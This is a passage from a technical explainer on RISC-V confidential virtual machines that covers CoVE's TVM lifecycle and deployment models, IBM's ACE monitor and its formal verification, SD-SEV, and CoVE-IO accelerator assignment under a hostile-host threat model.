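5. It supplies the initial program as measured pages. The call in *[RFC 06/48] RISC-V* takes a source address, a destination in confidential memory and a guest address. The TSM copies each page to the destination and hashes it there, where the host can no longer change it. The host can supply a doctored kernel, but the measurement will show it. For memory outside the initial program, the host adds zero pages, which the TSM clears so that the host cannot use them to insert code.
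6. It creates the virtual processors, donating pages for their saved registers. The host cannot read or edit these pages afterwards.
7. It finalises the TVM, which completes the measurement and changes the TVM's state from initialising to runnable. The TSM refuses to run the TVM before this step and refuses to add measured pages after it.

As in Sanctum, the host can read the initial image, so the tenant's secrets have to wait until after attestation.

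### Running it

To run a TVM, the host specifies the TVM and one of its virtual processors. The TSM loads that processor's registers, activates the TVM's G-stage tables and enters the guest. When the guest needs the host, or its time runs out, the TSM saves the registers and returns to the host. According to Patra (2023), in *[RFC 23/48] RISC-V*, the host determines the reason for the exit from trap information that the TSM has written to shared memory. A hostile host cannot make the guest resume at a different instruction, because the saved program counter is in confidential memory.

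Like the other designs, CoVE does not stop the host from withholding processor time, but its threat model covers a malicious TVM that tries to make the host unavailable.

If the guest accesses an address that has no memory yet, it exits to the host, which can convert a page and add it as a zero page. If the host offers a page that the same TVM already uses at another address, the TSM's ownership check rejects it too. Otherwise, a write to one address could overwrite the data at the other.

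These faults still reveal to the host which pages a guest uses and when it first uses them. The host can also make a call to invalidate pages of an existing TVM. If the TSM allowed this call freely, the host could provoke new faults and follow the guest's accesses page by page, as in the attacks that Sanctum's designers set out to stop. The CoVE threat model includes this kind of leak, but dividing the work between host and TSM does not by itself prevent it. Supplying all the memory before the TVM starts would at least avoid the first-use faults.

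Using larger pages would also save time. The 2023 Linux code handled only 4 KiB pages and converted each one when the guest first touched it, which Patra called expensive. A 64 GiB TVM has 16,777,216 pages of that size. The interface also allows pages of 2 MiB, 1 GiB and 512 GiB, so a host with suitable free memory could supply the same TVM with 64 pages of 1 GiB.

### Sharing pages, receiving interrupts and shutting down

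A TVM has to share some memory with the host to reach a network or disk. Only the guest can start the sharing, with a COVG call that names a range of its addresses. The TVM's virtual processors flush their old translations for the range, and the host then supplies ordinary pages for it with a COVH call. A hostile host can read and alter whatever the guest puts in the shared pages, so the guest has to encrypt its data and check what comes back.

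A Linux guest reserves a shared area as a bounce buffer and copies all its network and disk data through it. Ortiz notes that the copying causes high latency and poor throughput. Assigning a physical device directly to the TVM would avoid the copying but needs further protocols.

Drivers also control devices by reading and writing special addresses. The guest specifies which of these addresses the host should emulate, and the TSM forwards only accesses to those addresses. A hostile host can return malformed values to try to trigger a bug in the guest's driver. The TSM cannot determine whether a value is correct, so the drivers must guard against bad ones. The 2023 patches let the host emulate any address range that a guest driver mapped as a device. Patra acknowledged that this left some threats unaddressed and planned to adopt Intel's method, in which the guest accepts only approved devices.

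Interrupts raise a similar problem, because an interrupt that arrives at an unexpected moment can make a kernel misbehave. Each virtual processor has an interrupt file, a set of registers that records its pending interrupts. COVI binds this file to the TVM, and then only the trusted software and the guest can change it. The host has to go through the TSM to deliver an interrupt, and the guest can block unexpected interrupts. The draft blocks all interrupts by default, but the 2023 prototype allowed them all at boot to keep the code simple.

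When the TVM has finished, the host destroys it. Once the trusted software has cleared the TVM's pages, the host can give them to another TVM or reclaim them for ordinary use. If the host tries to reclaim a page that a TVM still owns, the TSM rejects the request.

### What a remote tenant can check

CoVE's evidence consists of three linked tokens, one each for the platform, the TSM and the TVM. The TSM signs the evidence for the TVM, and the certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer, as in Sanctum.

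The tenant therefore needs to know acceptable hashes for the firmware, the TSM and its own machine. In a cloud, these hashes may come from three organisations, and updating a component changes its hash. Besides the debugging setting, the evidence includes whether performance monitoring is active for the TVM.

CoVE also lets the guest add to its measurements while it runs. Suppose a TVM boots a standard Linux image and then downloads a 20 GB AI model. The guest can hash the model and ask the TSM to extend a runtime measurement with the result. Extending normally means hashing the old value together with the new one, so later software cannot erase an earlier entry. A remote party can then check which model the TVM loaded. (The guest calls listed by DragonOS also include one for reading measurements back.)

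This partly fixes a weakness of the enclave designs, whose attestations described only the initial program. The TSM still relies on the guest to report later events correctly, so an attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel can report the approved model's hash and load a different model.

For machines without a network connection, the 2025 white paper by Sahita and colleagues mentions a local form of attestation.

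### Three ways to deploy it

The calls are meant to stay the same wherever the TSM runs, so one version of Linux could work with all three deployment models. Matsushita and Kourai, in *Software-defined SEV for Confidential VMs Based on the Delegation Architecture in RISC-V*, describe them as follows:

| Model | TSM runs in | Host hypervisor runs in | What keeps the host out of TVM memory |
|---|---|---|---|
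| 1 | HS-mode | HS-mode, beside the TSM | A memory protection table |
| 2 | HS-mode | VS-mode, as a guest of the TSM | The TSM's G-stage page tables |
| 3 | M-mode | HS-mode | PMP registers |

All three need the hypervisor extension, and a root of trust if tenants want attestation. They also need a check on DMA.

Model 1 suits a large cloud host best because the hypervisor keeps its normal privileges and the MPT can cover scattered pages. Model 1 also needs the newest hardware. Model 2 can run on existing processors that have the hypervisor extension, according to the documentation of shadowfax, an open-source CoVE project still under development.

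The drawback of model 2 is that the host becomes a guest. All its memory accesses go through two stages of translation, and its ordinary virtual machines become guests inside a guest, which generally makes them slower. To limit traps, the TSM and the host share a memory area where the host can read and write its virtual hypervisor registers. As of 2023, nobody had measured how much slower the ordinary virtual machines would be.

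Model 3 avoids both problems but puts the whole TSM in M-mode, where a bug can expose the entire machine. IBM's ACE uses this model.

### Salus and the Linux patches

Rivos, the company behind the 2023 CoVE paper, wrote an open-source TSM called Salus in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The Linux patches ran with Salus in model 2 on the QEMU emulator. Salus did not fully support guests inside a guest, so this setup could run TVMs but could not fully replace an ordinary cloud hypervisor.

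Matsushita and Kourai measured the compiled size of the trusted software in the model 2 implementation at 2,124 KB, compared with 113 KB for its firmware alone. They attribute the difference to the TSM, which is much like a hypervisor in this model. A TSM described as minimal can therefore be many times larger than the firmware beneath it, although compiled size is only a rough guide to risk.

Patra sent the Linux proposal to the kernel's mailing list in April 2023. Its 48 patches added about 3,200 lines, mostly to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Patra described the series as very early work. The remaining work included attestation, IOMMU support, larger pages, model 1 and hardening the guest against a hostile host. A tenant could not have used this version safely, because without attestation they could not check what was running.

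The next day, the KVM developer Sean Christopherson sharply criticised the proposal. KVM developers for x86 and Arm had spent about three years on a common way to give guests memory that the host cannot access, and the RISC-V patches did not use it. Christopherson also found several serious bugs in five lines of one patch, including a possible deadlock and a failure to handle the deletion of memory regions. In *Re*, Patra (2023) apologised for the oversights and agreed to move to the common mechanism as soon as possible. Both criticisms concern the Linux code more than CoVE itself, though Patra noted that CoVE defined no call for deleting a confidential memory region.

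Progress since then has been slow. RISE, an industry group that develops RISC-V software, made KVM support for CoVE a priority for the first half of 2024. Its project page, *LK_02_012* (2023), lists both development and upstreaming as ongoing and names no Linux version that includes the work. In August 2025, the white paper still gave the end of 2025 as a target for starting public discussion of such patches.

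The specification has also developed slowly. Version 0.7 came out as a release candidate in 2024, and Sahita and Patra expected to revise it to "stable" before a public review. Matsushita and Kourai still cite that version in 2026. RISC-V International had not ratified the specification when its repository last changed in December 2025, and everything in the documents may change, according to the readme reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *riscv-non-isa/riscv-ap-tee*. That month, Michaud and colleagues judged CoVE not completely ready for general use and found that no hardware existed for some of the extensions it needs.

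### Model 1 on real hardware

Matsushita and Kourai wrote that no implementation of model 1 existed yet. The first sign of a change is *CoVE in Action*, a talk for the Linux Plumbers Conference of 5–7 October 2026. In the abstract, Cui and He (2026) announce a demonstration of model 1 running end to end on a real RISC-V chip. Cui works at Damo, Alibaba's research institute, and He works at LingCage.

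The demonstration builds on OpenSBI and on Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Many cloud operators already deploy their software in containers, which package an application with the files it needs. With Kata, an operator could put a container in a TVM without learning to use the CoVE calls. Tenants verify the TVM through RATS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's framework for remote attestation.

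The abstract does not name the chip, give performance figures or make clear how the platform separates the two domains. It describes the platform as standard silicon without special hardware or proprietary extensions, but Model 1 normally relies on MPTs, whose specification was still a draft that summer. The chip may implement a version of that draft, or the firmware may use PMP registers, which the 2025 white paper permits. With PMP, the confidential domain would have to fit in a few contiguous regions. The demonstration would then show that the software works, but provide little evidence of how it would handle a host that continually converts scattered pages.

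### Leaving the page tables to the hypervisor

AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the TSM. The hypervisor keeps control of the second-stage page tables, and the processor checks each translation against a reverse map table, which records the virtual machine and guest address assigned to each physical page. Matsushita and Kourai, at the Kyushu Institute of Technology, reproduced this approach on RISC-V as software-defined SEV (SD-SEV), in which a module in the M-mode firmware maintains the table.

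The module must check every new translation, so SD-SEV adds a page success exception. The hart raises it after translating an address on a TLB miss. The module then compares the result with the table, and only a correct translation enters the TLB.

Suppose the table assigns physical page 0x2F1 to guest page 0x83 of machine 1. A hostile hypervisor maps guest page 0x84 to the same physical page, so that the guest overwrites its own data. When the guest uses page 0x84, the module finds 0x83 in the table and detects the attack. The hypervisor could instead move guest page 0x83 to a different physical page and update the table to match. Each update clears a "validated" mark that only the guest can set, so the module detects this too. In tests, SD-SEV detected both attacks, along with a direct read by the hypervisor and a modified guest kernel.

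Because no processor has the new exception, Matsushita and Kourai tested SD-SEV on QEMU:

| Test | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Computation | 4.6% |
| Reading memory | 29% |
| Writing memory | 25% |
| Reading a file | 40% |
| Writing a file | 33% |
| Network traffic between two confidential machines | 90% |

Each check took only 0.85 microseconds, but there were very many of them. The network test was affected most because the hypervisor's own memory accesses also cause exceptions, and emulating a network device requires many such accesses. A larger emulated TLB made memory reads 50% faster but did not improve the network test.

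A confidential machine with 1 GB of memory took 5.5 times as long to boot as an ordinary one. A second gigabyte added 3.1 seconds because the hypervisor has to register each page and the guest has to validate it. At that rate, a machine with 64 GB would need more than three extra minutes. These times come from an emulator, so they are a better guide to which steps take the most work than to the speed of a real chip.

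In return, the trusted firmware grew by only 4%, from 267 to 277 KB. This comparison makes SD-SEV look somewhat better than it is, because its own module has 1,061 lines but it also uses 75,166 lines of source code from a cryptographic library. SD-SEV also does not encrypt memory, so it lacks the protection against physical attacks that AMD's hardware provides. Matsushita and Kourai plan to speed it up by having the processor do most of the checks, which would require more of the special hardware that SD-SEV was meant to avoid.

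## ACE and the formal verification of the monitor

A bug in the monitor can expose every tenant, so IBM's Assured Confidential Execution (ACE) aims to keep its monitor simple enough to prove correct. Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (*ACE*, 2025) wrote the monitor in Rust and published it as open source. It runs in M-mode and does the work of both the security monitor and CoVE's TSM.

### A design for machines with a fixed job

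ACE is meant for mid-range and high-end embedded computers, such as controllers in cars and industrial plants. These computers run a few well-understood programs for long periods, and their makers often have to satisfy regulators. The strictest level of the Common Criteria, a standard for certifying secure products, requires mathematical proofs of a system's properties. Slides from the ACE team, published in 2024 by NIST, the US standards institute, also listed multi-tenant clouds and language-model training as uses, but the 2025 design gives up some of the flexibility a cloud would need.

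The attacker in ACE's threat model controls the hypervisor, can run other TVMs, and can feed the victim false data through virtual devices. Ozga and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so ACE does not encrypt memory. They also assume that the tenant's software has no bugs, that the processor works correctly, and that each switch between the TVM and the hypervisor clears all traces from the caches.

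ACE needs the hypervisor extension and PMP but no memory protection tables. At boot, the monitor divides main memory into an ordinary region for the hypervisor and a confidential region for itself and the TVMs. The division stays fixed until the next reset. Two PMP entries are enough for any number of TVMs, because the monitor separates the TVMs from one another with their second-stage page tables. However, the hypervisor cannot reclaim unused confidential memory, which is acceptable on a controller whose memory needs are known in advance but wasteful on a cloud server.

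### Promoting a virtual machine

Under the full CoVE interface, a host builds a TVM through a series of calls. ACE converts an ordinary virtual machine into a TVM with a single call, which Ozga and colleagues call promotion:

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine into ordinary memory and starts it.
2. At a point that its owner has chosen, the virtual machine requests promotion. The hypervisor forwards the request to the monitor with the machine's register values and the addresses of its page table, its hardware description and an attestation file.
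3. The monitor walks the page table and copies every page that is not all zeros into confidential memory.
4. It hashes the copied pages, the hardware description and the register values.
5. It compares the hashes with those the owner expects, and lets the TVM run only if they match.

The hypervisor wrote the page table, so it could insert the address of a page that belongs to another TVM. If the monitor didn't check this address, it would copy the victim's data into the attacker's TVM. ACE's monitor checks that every address from the hypervisor lies in ordinary memory. It also gives confidential and ordinary addresses different Rust types, so the compiler rejects code that uses one in place of the other.

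Promotion leaves no half-built TVM for the hypervisor to tamper with. It also reduces the number of calls the monitor has to check. ACE adds three calls for managing TVMs (promote, run and destroy), whereas Ozga and colleagues count 18 more in full CoVE for managing page tables and building a TVM in stages. However, the hart can do nothing else while the monitor copies the VM. Embedded systems can create their TVMs at start-up, but a cloud host would have to tolerate this pause whenever a customer started a large VM.

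The ACE team worked with the RISC-V group that writes CoVE and extended the CoVE draft to cover embedded systems. This extension became deployment model 3. IBM's *Assured Confidential Execution (ACE) for RISC-V*, the project's code repository, describes ACE as an implementation of that model. The team also extended Rivos's Linux patches.

### One exit to the hypervisor

Suppose a TVM wants to send a network packet. It encrypts the packet, puts it in a page that it shares with the hypervisor, and writes to a control address of its virtual network card. The hypervisor emulates the card, so the write traps to the monitor:

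1. The monitor saves the TVM's registers in confidential memory.
2. It identifies the cause of the trap and selects the handler for device accesses, which extracts only the information that the hypervisor needs to emulate the write.
3. It blocks access to confidential memory, clears the TLB and other caches, and restores the hypervisor's registers with the extracted information added.
4. The hypervisor sends the packet and asks the monitor to resume the TVM.
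5. The monitor makes the switch in reverse and restores the TVM's registers. If the TVM had read from the card instead, the monitor would also pass on the value that the hypervisor returned.

A programming error in a handler could leak a secret, so each handler has three parts with different access. One part can read the caller's registers, another does the work, and the last can write only to the registers of the side that receives the result. Rust's visibility rules enforce these limits at compile time.

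The hypervisor also delivers device interrupts to the TVM by number. The monitor passes on only those that the TVM has agreed to receive.

### Attestation without a network

Remote attestation requires the tenant and the machine to exchange messages, which is impossible for a controller with no network connection. ACE's local attestation instead uses a file, the TEE attestation payload (TAP), that the owner delivers with the virtual machine.

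To make a TAP, the owner encrypts the expected hashes and any secrets with a random key. The owner then encrypts that key with the public key of the target machine's monitor and attaches the result, called a lockbox. If the same virtual machine needs to run on three controllers, the owner attaches three lockboxes to one TAP. ACE uses ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, for the lockbox.

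During promotion, the monitor opens its lockbox, decrypts the payload and compares the hashes. If they match, it stores the secrets in confidential memory until the TVM requests them. The hypervisor carries the TAP but cannot read it. If the hypervisor alters the virtual machine, the hashes differ and the monitor does not run it.

The owner receives no confirmation that any of this happened. If the owner withdraws an old version because of a security flaw, an offline machine receives no notice, and the published scheme has no expiry date or version counter to stop a hypervisor from starting that version again. The most obvious use of a delivered secret is to unlock the TVM's encrypted disk. IBM's sample TVM can already retrieve a test secret, but the repository lists integration with disk encryption as work in progress.

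### The 2025 tests

Ozga and colleagues tested ACE on a SiFive P550 board with four cores at 1.4 GHz, 16 GB of memory and eight PMP entries. They describe this as the first evaluation of confidential virtual machines on RISC-V hardware.

| Test | TVM compared with an ordinary virtual machine |
|---|---|
| Computation (CoreMark) with 4, 8 and 16 virtual processors | 3.3%, 2.3% and 0.7% slower |
| Linux kernel operations (LEBench) | Mostly similar; page faults and memory mapping 5% to 16% faster; reading the clock much slower |
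| Nginx web server | About 48% of the throughput |
| Nginx with more virtual processors than cores | Throughput up to eight times lower |
| Time from creation to remote login | Up to 30 seconds instead of about 10 |

Computation slows very little because it seldom involves the monitor. The web server slows more because every packet passes through a shared buffer and every switch to the hypervisor clears the caches. The test requested a file of only 615 bytes, so the switches made up much of the work. Serving larger files would probably show less slowdown.

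The monitor has about 8,000 lines of Rust. It keeps a 9-byte record for each page or larger block of confidential memory, and these records take up at most 2.25 MiB per GiB.

The board lacked several things that a secure product would need. It had no IOPMP, so the hardware could not stop a hypervisor that controls a DMA device from reading confidential memory. It also had no root of trust, and the team wrote the attestation key into the code. The monitor had to emulate a timer and a clock that CoVE expects from the hardware. The TVMs used only devices that the hypervisor emulated, and none of the reported tests measured several tenants' TVMs running side by side. Despite these limits, the results are good evidence that ACE is fast enough for computation on an existing chip.

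### Proving that no page belongs to two machines

A formal proof can show that a monitor behaves correctly for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. To write a proof, engineers describe the program and its required behaviour in mathematical logic, then show that the program always meets the requirements. In a machine-checked proof, a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) verifies each step, so a reader has to trust Rocq's small checking program but not the engineers' reasoning.

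*Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) outlines a proof that no physical page belongs to two virtual machines. The monitor represents each page by a token, a record of the page's address and size. To give the page to a TVM, it moves the token into that TVM's page table record. In Rust, code cannot use a value after moving it, so the compiler rejects code that would hand out the same token twice.

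The proof relies on three invariants, which are statements that must remain true throughout:

- Only the boot code creates tokens.
- No two tokens cover overlapping memory.
- Code must own a page's token to read or write the page.

Suppose that physical page 0x2F1 belongs to both TVM A and TVM B. Then each TVM's page table must own a token that covers the page. The page tables cannot both own the same token, because Rust does not allow two owners, and they cannot own different tokens, because tokens cannot overlap. The page therefore cannot belong to both TVMs.

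The harder task is to prove that the code preserves the invariants. The monitor now also splits large pages, for example a 2 MiB page into 512 pages of 4 KiB, which creates tokens long after boot. The proof must therefore show that splitting uses up the large token and that the new tokens cover separate parts of its memory.

### From annotated Rust to Rocq

Rust's compiler cannot check the split by itself because the code that creates a token is in an `unsafe` block, which marks operations whose safety the programmer has to guarantee. ACE's monitor has 55 such blocks, totaling about 240 lines. An error in any of them could undermine the compiler's guarantees for the rest of the code.

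RefinedRust is a verification tool that can handle these blocks. Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, extended it to support more of the Rust language and applied it to ACE. A function goes through these steps:

1. An engineer annotates the function with a precondition, which must hold when it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns.
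2. The Rust compiler checks the function and translates it into a simpler intermediate form.
3. RefinedRust translates the intermediate form and the annotations into Rocq, and generates a theorem and a template for its proof.
4. RefinedRust's automation works through the function and proves as much as it can.
5. The engineer proves the rest by hand, and Rocq checks the whole proof.

One function in ACE reads an 8-byte word from a page. Its annotations require the offset to be a multiple of 8 and the offset plus 8 to be at most the page size, so the last valid offset in a 4,096-byte page is 4,088. The proof shows that the function returns the correct word for every valid offset.

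The proof about splitting uses separation logic, in which a statement can include ownership of a region of memory. At the start, the function owns all 2 MiB. Each pass of its loop transfers a 4 KiB piece to a new token, so after 200 passes the function owns only the last 312 pieces. It can't transfer the same piece twice because it no longer owns it. RefinedRust could not construct this proof automatically, and Gäher and colleagues needed 191 lines of manual proof for the 16-line function.

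### How much of ACE is proved

By October 2026, Gäher and colleagues had verified about 600 lines:

| Component | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of manual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers and error handling | 129 | 8 | 17 |
| Confidential addresses | 36 | 28 | 0 |
| Ordinary addresses | 34 | 25 | 0 |
| Page sizes | 81 | 7 | 3 |
| Page tokens | 103 | 66 | 369 |
| Page allocator | 217 | 183 | 1,066 |
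| Total | 600 | 317 | 1,455 |

The proofs cover 600 lines of Rust code and establish that each function meets its specification, never makes an invalid memory access and never stops with a runtime error. The verification also involved writing about 1,350 lines of supporting definitions and theory.

That is about 7.5% of the 8,000 lines that Ozga and colleagues reported in 2025. The verified part is important because the rest of the monitor relies on it to allocate memory. But the proofs do not yet cover the code that writes the TVMs' page tables, switches between TVM and hypervisor, promotes a virtual machine or checks a TAP. Even if the allocator gives TVM A the right page, a bug in the page-table code could still map that page for TVM B. So it is not yet proved for the whole monitor that no page belongs to two machines or that a TVM's data stays confidential. IBM plans to prove both.

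Verification has already uncovered two bugs in the page allocator that the engineers had missed when they read the code to write its specification. One was an incorrect bounds check. Attackers could not exploit it in the current monitor, but a later change elsewhere could have made it dangerous. The other bug caused the monitor to lose part of its memory at boot. ACE's developers recheck the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, so a new bug in a verified function should make its proof fail.

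The remaining 7,400 lines of code would need about 18,000 lines of manual proof at the same ratio of proof to code. This is a rough estimate, since the page allocator is unusually intricate. AI could in principle write many of these lines, because Rocq would reject a wrong proof however it was written. Gäher and colleagues describe the manual steps as work for proof engineers and report no use of AI.

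### Sanctum's model and Serval's monitors

Researchers had verified other enclave systems before ACE, with different compromises. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) defines an idealised enclave platform and proves that an attacker on it cannot affect an enclave except through its inputs, learn more than the platform is meant to reveal, or make a different program produce the same measurement.

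They then modelled Sanctum and proved that every operation in the model corresponds to one on the ideal platform, so the three properties also hold for the model. The proof covers the shared cache and requires that an address inside an enclave never uses the same cache set as an address outside, which Sanctum's regions ensure. For their model of Intel's SGX, the proof holds only against a weaker attacker, who observes neither the cache nor the page tables.

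The models and proofs total about 9,100 lines, and a computer checked them in under five minutes. But Subramanyan and colleagues assumed a single core and verified a description of Sanctum rather than the monitor's code, so a programmer could still make a mistake when implementing the monitor.

Serval, a tool that Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues presented in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019), checks the finished machine code. It runs a program with unknown values instead of actual numbers. For a short program that computes the sign of a number x, Serval follows every branch and obtains a formula that gives −1 if x is negative, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An automatic solver then searches for a value of x for which the formula's result differs from the specification. If none exists, the program meets the specification.

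Nelson and colleagues moved two existing monitors, CertiKOS and Komodo, to RISC-V and verified them this way. Each has about 2,000 lines and took roughly four person-weeks to port and verify. Besides correctness, they proved noninterference, which means that one program's secrets cannot affect what another observes. In simplified form, if states s₁ and s₂ look the same to an observer, they must still look the same after any action a:

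s₁ ~ s₂ ⇒ step(s₁, a) ~ step(s₂, a)

Verifying a monitor with Serval takes much less work than writing Rocq proofs by hand, but it restricts the monitor. Serval cannot handle code that runs on several cores at once or loops without a fixed limit. The port of Komodo also had no attestation. ACE's monitor runs on several harts and walks complex data structures, so it would be hard to verify with Serval.

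Nelson and colleagues examined Keystone less thoroughly. They wrote a specification from their understanding of its design, proved safety properties of that specification, and compared it with the code by hand. The comparison showed that Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves, which could influence it, and that its monitor checked page tables unnecessarily. Serval also found a buffer overflow and an invalid shift operation in the code. Keystone's developers fixed all four problems, but the monitor as a whole remains unverified.

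Related work has verified code that sets PMP registers. PLSysSec's *TickTock*, a version of the embedded operating system Tock, has verified memory isolation between applications, including on RISC-V chips. It is not a monitor for confidential virtual machines.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof about software assumes that the hardware follows its specification. While testing Serval, Nelson and colleagues found two bugs in the U54 core, which is also on the board Keystone's designers used. One made PMP checks too strict for large pages. The other let software in any privilege mode read the performance counters, which could reveal what other programs were doing. The researchers had to change the verified monitors to work around both bugs.

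Timing leaks are another gap. ACE's model assumes that the processor can clear all traces of earlier execution. Even if it can, clearing the caches at each switch does not stop an attacker on another core from timing a shared cache while the TVM runs. Subramanyan and colleagues did cover shared cache sets, but left other timing attacks for future extensions.

RefinedRust verifies the compiler's intermediate form of the code, so a bug in a later compiler stage could still produce faulty machine code. Gäher and colleagues also have to trust their translation into Rocq and their mathematical model of Rust. Serval checks the machine code itself, which removes the need to trust the compiler, but its proofs depend on its own model of the RISC-V instructions.

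ACE's monitor, like Keystone's, shares M-mode with OpenSBI, which is a more immediate problem. A bug in OpenSBI could overwrite the page tokens, and the proofs about them would no longer apply. Ozga and colleagues use OpenSBI as a library so that they can later replace it or move it out of M-mode, as Miralis does with vendor firmware. Until then, even a complete proof of the 8,000 lines would leave a large part of the trusted code unverified.

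Finally, a program can satisfy a specification that permits a leak. The original CertiKOS had a machine-checked proof of noninterference, but the system numbered new processes in sequence. If each process could have ten children, those of process 3 would be 31, 32, 33 and so on. Process 33 could infer from its own number that its parent had already created two others. The proof was still valid because its specification did not restrict what a parent revealed to a new child. Nelson and colleagues found the leak by using a stricter specification, and changed the interface so that the parent chooses the number. A proof assistant cannot determine whether a specification is strict enough, so Ozga and colleagues still require experts to audit ACE's specification.

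## Assigning accelerators to a confidential virtual machine

ACE's tests used only devices that the hypervisor emulated. A large AI model needs a physical accelerator, usually a card with its own memory and firmware on the PCI Express (PCIe) bus. By default, data moving between the TVM and the card has to pass through a bounce buffer in shared memory, as network and disk data do. CoVE-IO, a draft extension of CoVE, lets the TVM check the card and then give it direct access to private memory.

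### One block of weights through a bounce buffer

Suppose a TVM loads a 64 GiB model in blocks of 2 MiB. Without direct access, each block takes this path:

1. The host reads the encrypted block from disk into shared memory.
2. The guest decrypts it into private memory.
3. The accelerator's driver in the guest encrypts the block again, with a key that it shares with the accelerator, and writes the result to a bounce buffer in shared memory.
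4. The accelerator reads the bounce buffer by DMA.
5. The accelerator checks that nobody has altered the block and decrypts it in its own memory.

The second encryption is necessary only because the accelerator can't read private memory. For each block, the harts read 2 MiB and write another 2 MiB before the accelerator can start. Loading the model's 32,768 blocks therefore adds 128 GiB of memory traffic and requires the harts to encrypt 64 GiB. The weights may need this extra copy only once, but prompts and results need it with every request.

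With direct access, the accelerator would read the block from private memory right after step 2. Circuits at the two ends of the PCIe link would encrypt the block on the way.

Accelerators need more than a bounce buffer, as *AMD SEV-TIO* (AMD, 2023) explains. A network card can forward encrypted data without being able to read it, because the software at the far end has the key. An accelerator computes on the plain data, so it needs its own key and encryption protocol. Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs have such a protocol. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), they exchange data with the processor through bounce buffers protected by AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and detects changes to it.

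RISC-V International's *RISC-V AP-TEE-IO TG Charter*, which set up the group that writes CoVE-IO, gives two reasons for the work: copying through shared memory is slow, and it rules out accelerators for heavy computation. The second reason holds for any accelerator that has no encryption protocol of its own, but not for Nvidia's GPUs, which do work through shared memory.

### Checking a device before trusting it

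CoVE-IO relies on three industry protocols that do not depend on the processor family:

- The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) authenticates a device and sets up an encrypted session with it.
- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic on the PCIe link.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when the host may configure a device and when the device may access memory.

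CoVE-IO itself only defines the calls through which RISC-V software uses them. On the accelerator, a component called the device security manager (DSM) deals with the TSM. One card can offer several interfaces and serve a different virtual machine through each, while the host's driver manages the card as a whole. Each interface is always in one of four TDISP states:

| State | Can the host change the security settings? | Can the device access memory? | Purpose |
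|---|---|---|---|
| UNLOCKED | Yes | Ordinary memory only | The host sets up the device |
| LOCKED | No | No | The TVM inspects the device |
| RUN | No | Yes, including the TVM's private memory | The TVM uses the device |
| ERROR | No | No | The device wipes confidential data |

Ortiz gives the three main calls. An assignment goes as follows, with the host as the most likely cheat at nearly every step:

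1. The host calls `covh_connect_device`, and the TSM opens an SPDM session with the DSM. The accelerator proves its identity with a private key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. Even if the host carries the messages, as it does in AMD's version, it cannot read the session's traffic or alter it unnoticed. It could present a fake accelerator, but the fake would lack a valid certificate.
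2. The TSM generates the IDE keys and gives them to the accelerator and to the root port, which is the processor's end of the link. Here the cheat could be someone with a probe, or a malicious PCIe switch between the two ends. Both would see only encrypted traffic, and the receiving end would detect any change. Another card cannot pose as the accelerator because it does not have the keys.
3. The host calls `covh_bind_interface` to assign the accelerator to the TVM, which moves the interface from UNLOCKED to LOCKED. Without the lock, the host could wait until the TVM had inspected the accelerator and then change a setting, for example the address of its control registers. A locked interface either ignores such a change or goes into the ERROR state.
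4. The TVM reads the evidence: the certificates, signed measurements of the firmware and settings, and a report on the interface. The host might have installed old firmware with a known flaw, which the measurements reveal. It might also have mapped the control registers in the wrong order, or mapped some of them to a different device. The TVM can detect this by comparing the mapping with the interface report. It can judge the evidence itself or send it to a remote verifier.
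5. The TVM gives the TSM its decision. If it accepts, `covh_start_interface` moves the interface to RUN, and the TSM opens the TVM's memory in the IOMMU. The host gains nothing by trying to start the interface early, because the TSM must not enable any access before the TVM has accepted.

From then on, the TVM also reads and writes the accelerator's control registers directly, so the host no longer sees its commands.

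The host can still take the accelerator away. AMD's version allows this at any time without the guest's cooperation, in case the guest has crashed. Under TDISP, the accelerator must erase the tenant's data before it returns to the UNLOCKED state. This is more practical than having a monitor clear the device from outside, as in CURE, but the tenant has to trust the accelerator to erase the data properly.

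If the card serves several tenants, it also has to keep their data apart internally, and RISC-V's specifications leave that to the manufacturer.

### How the IOMMU opens private memory

When an accelerator is assigned to a TVM, the IOMMU's second-stage page table must map the TVM's memory. If the TVM's guest page 0x83 is at physical page 0x2F1, the table translates the accelerator's request for guest page 0x83 to that physical page. The guest and the accelerator can then use the same addresses for the same data.

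The accelerator's device context also holds an identifier for the virtual machine, according to the *Data Structures* chapter of RISC-V International's IOMMU specification. When the TSM removes a page from the TVM, it can use this identifier to flush the IOMMU's old translations for that machine. Otherwise the accelerator might keep writing to a page that has already been reassigned.

A PCIe device signals an interrupt by writing to a special address, and the IOMMU can recognise that address and direct the write to the virtual machine's own interrupt file.

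### Why devices need their own permission check

Devices cannot rely on the hart register that selects a domain's memory protection table (MPT) because, as Sahita and colleagues point out, a device stays active when its domain is not running on any hart.

In the earlier example, the host gave physical page 0x48A2F1 to the confidential domain. Suppose the TVM has told its accelerator to read weights from this page, and the host domain then takes over every hart. The host's MPT denies access to the page, so if the hardware checked the accelerator against the table in use on the harts, it would refuse a legitimate read. Worse, while the confidential domain was running, the hardware would let the host's network card copy the tenant's weights.

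The permission therefore has to depend on the device that sends the request, and the tables of all domains must be active for DMA at all times. A companion to the MPT called IO-MPT provides this in three stages:

1. A classifier uses the device's identifier to determine which domain it belongs to.
2. The IOMMU assigned to that domain translates the address.
3. A checker looks up the resulting physical address in that domain's MPT.

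The hardware checks the accelerator's request against the confidential domain's table and allows it, whichever domain the harts are running. It checks the network card's request against the host's table, which gives no permission for page 0x48A2F1, so the request fails. A device has no trap handler to jump to, so the hardware may log an error for the RDSM instead.

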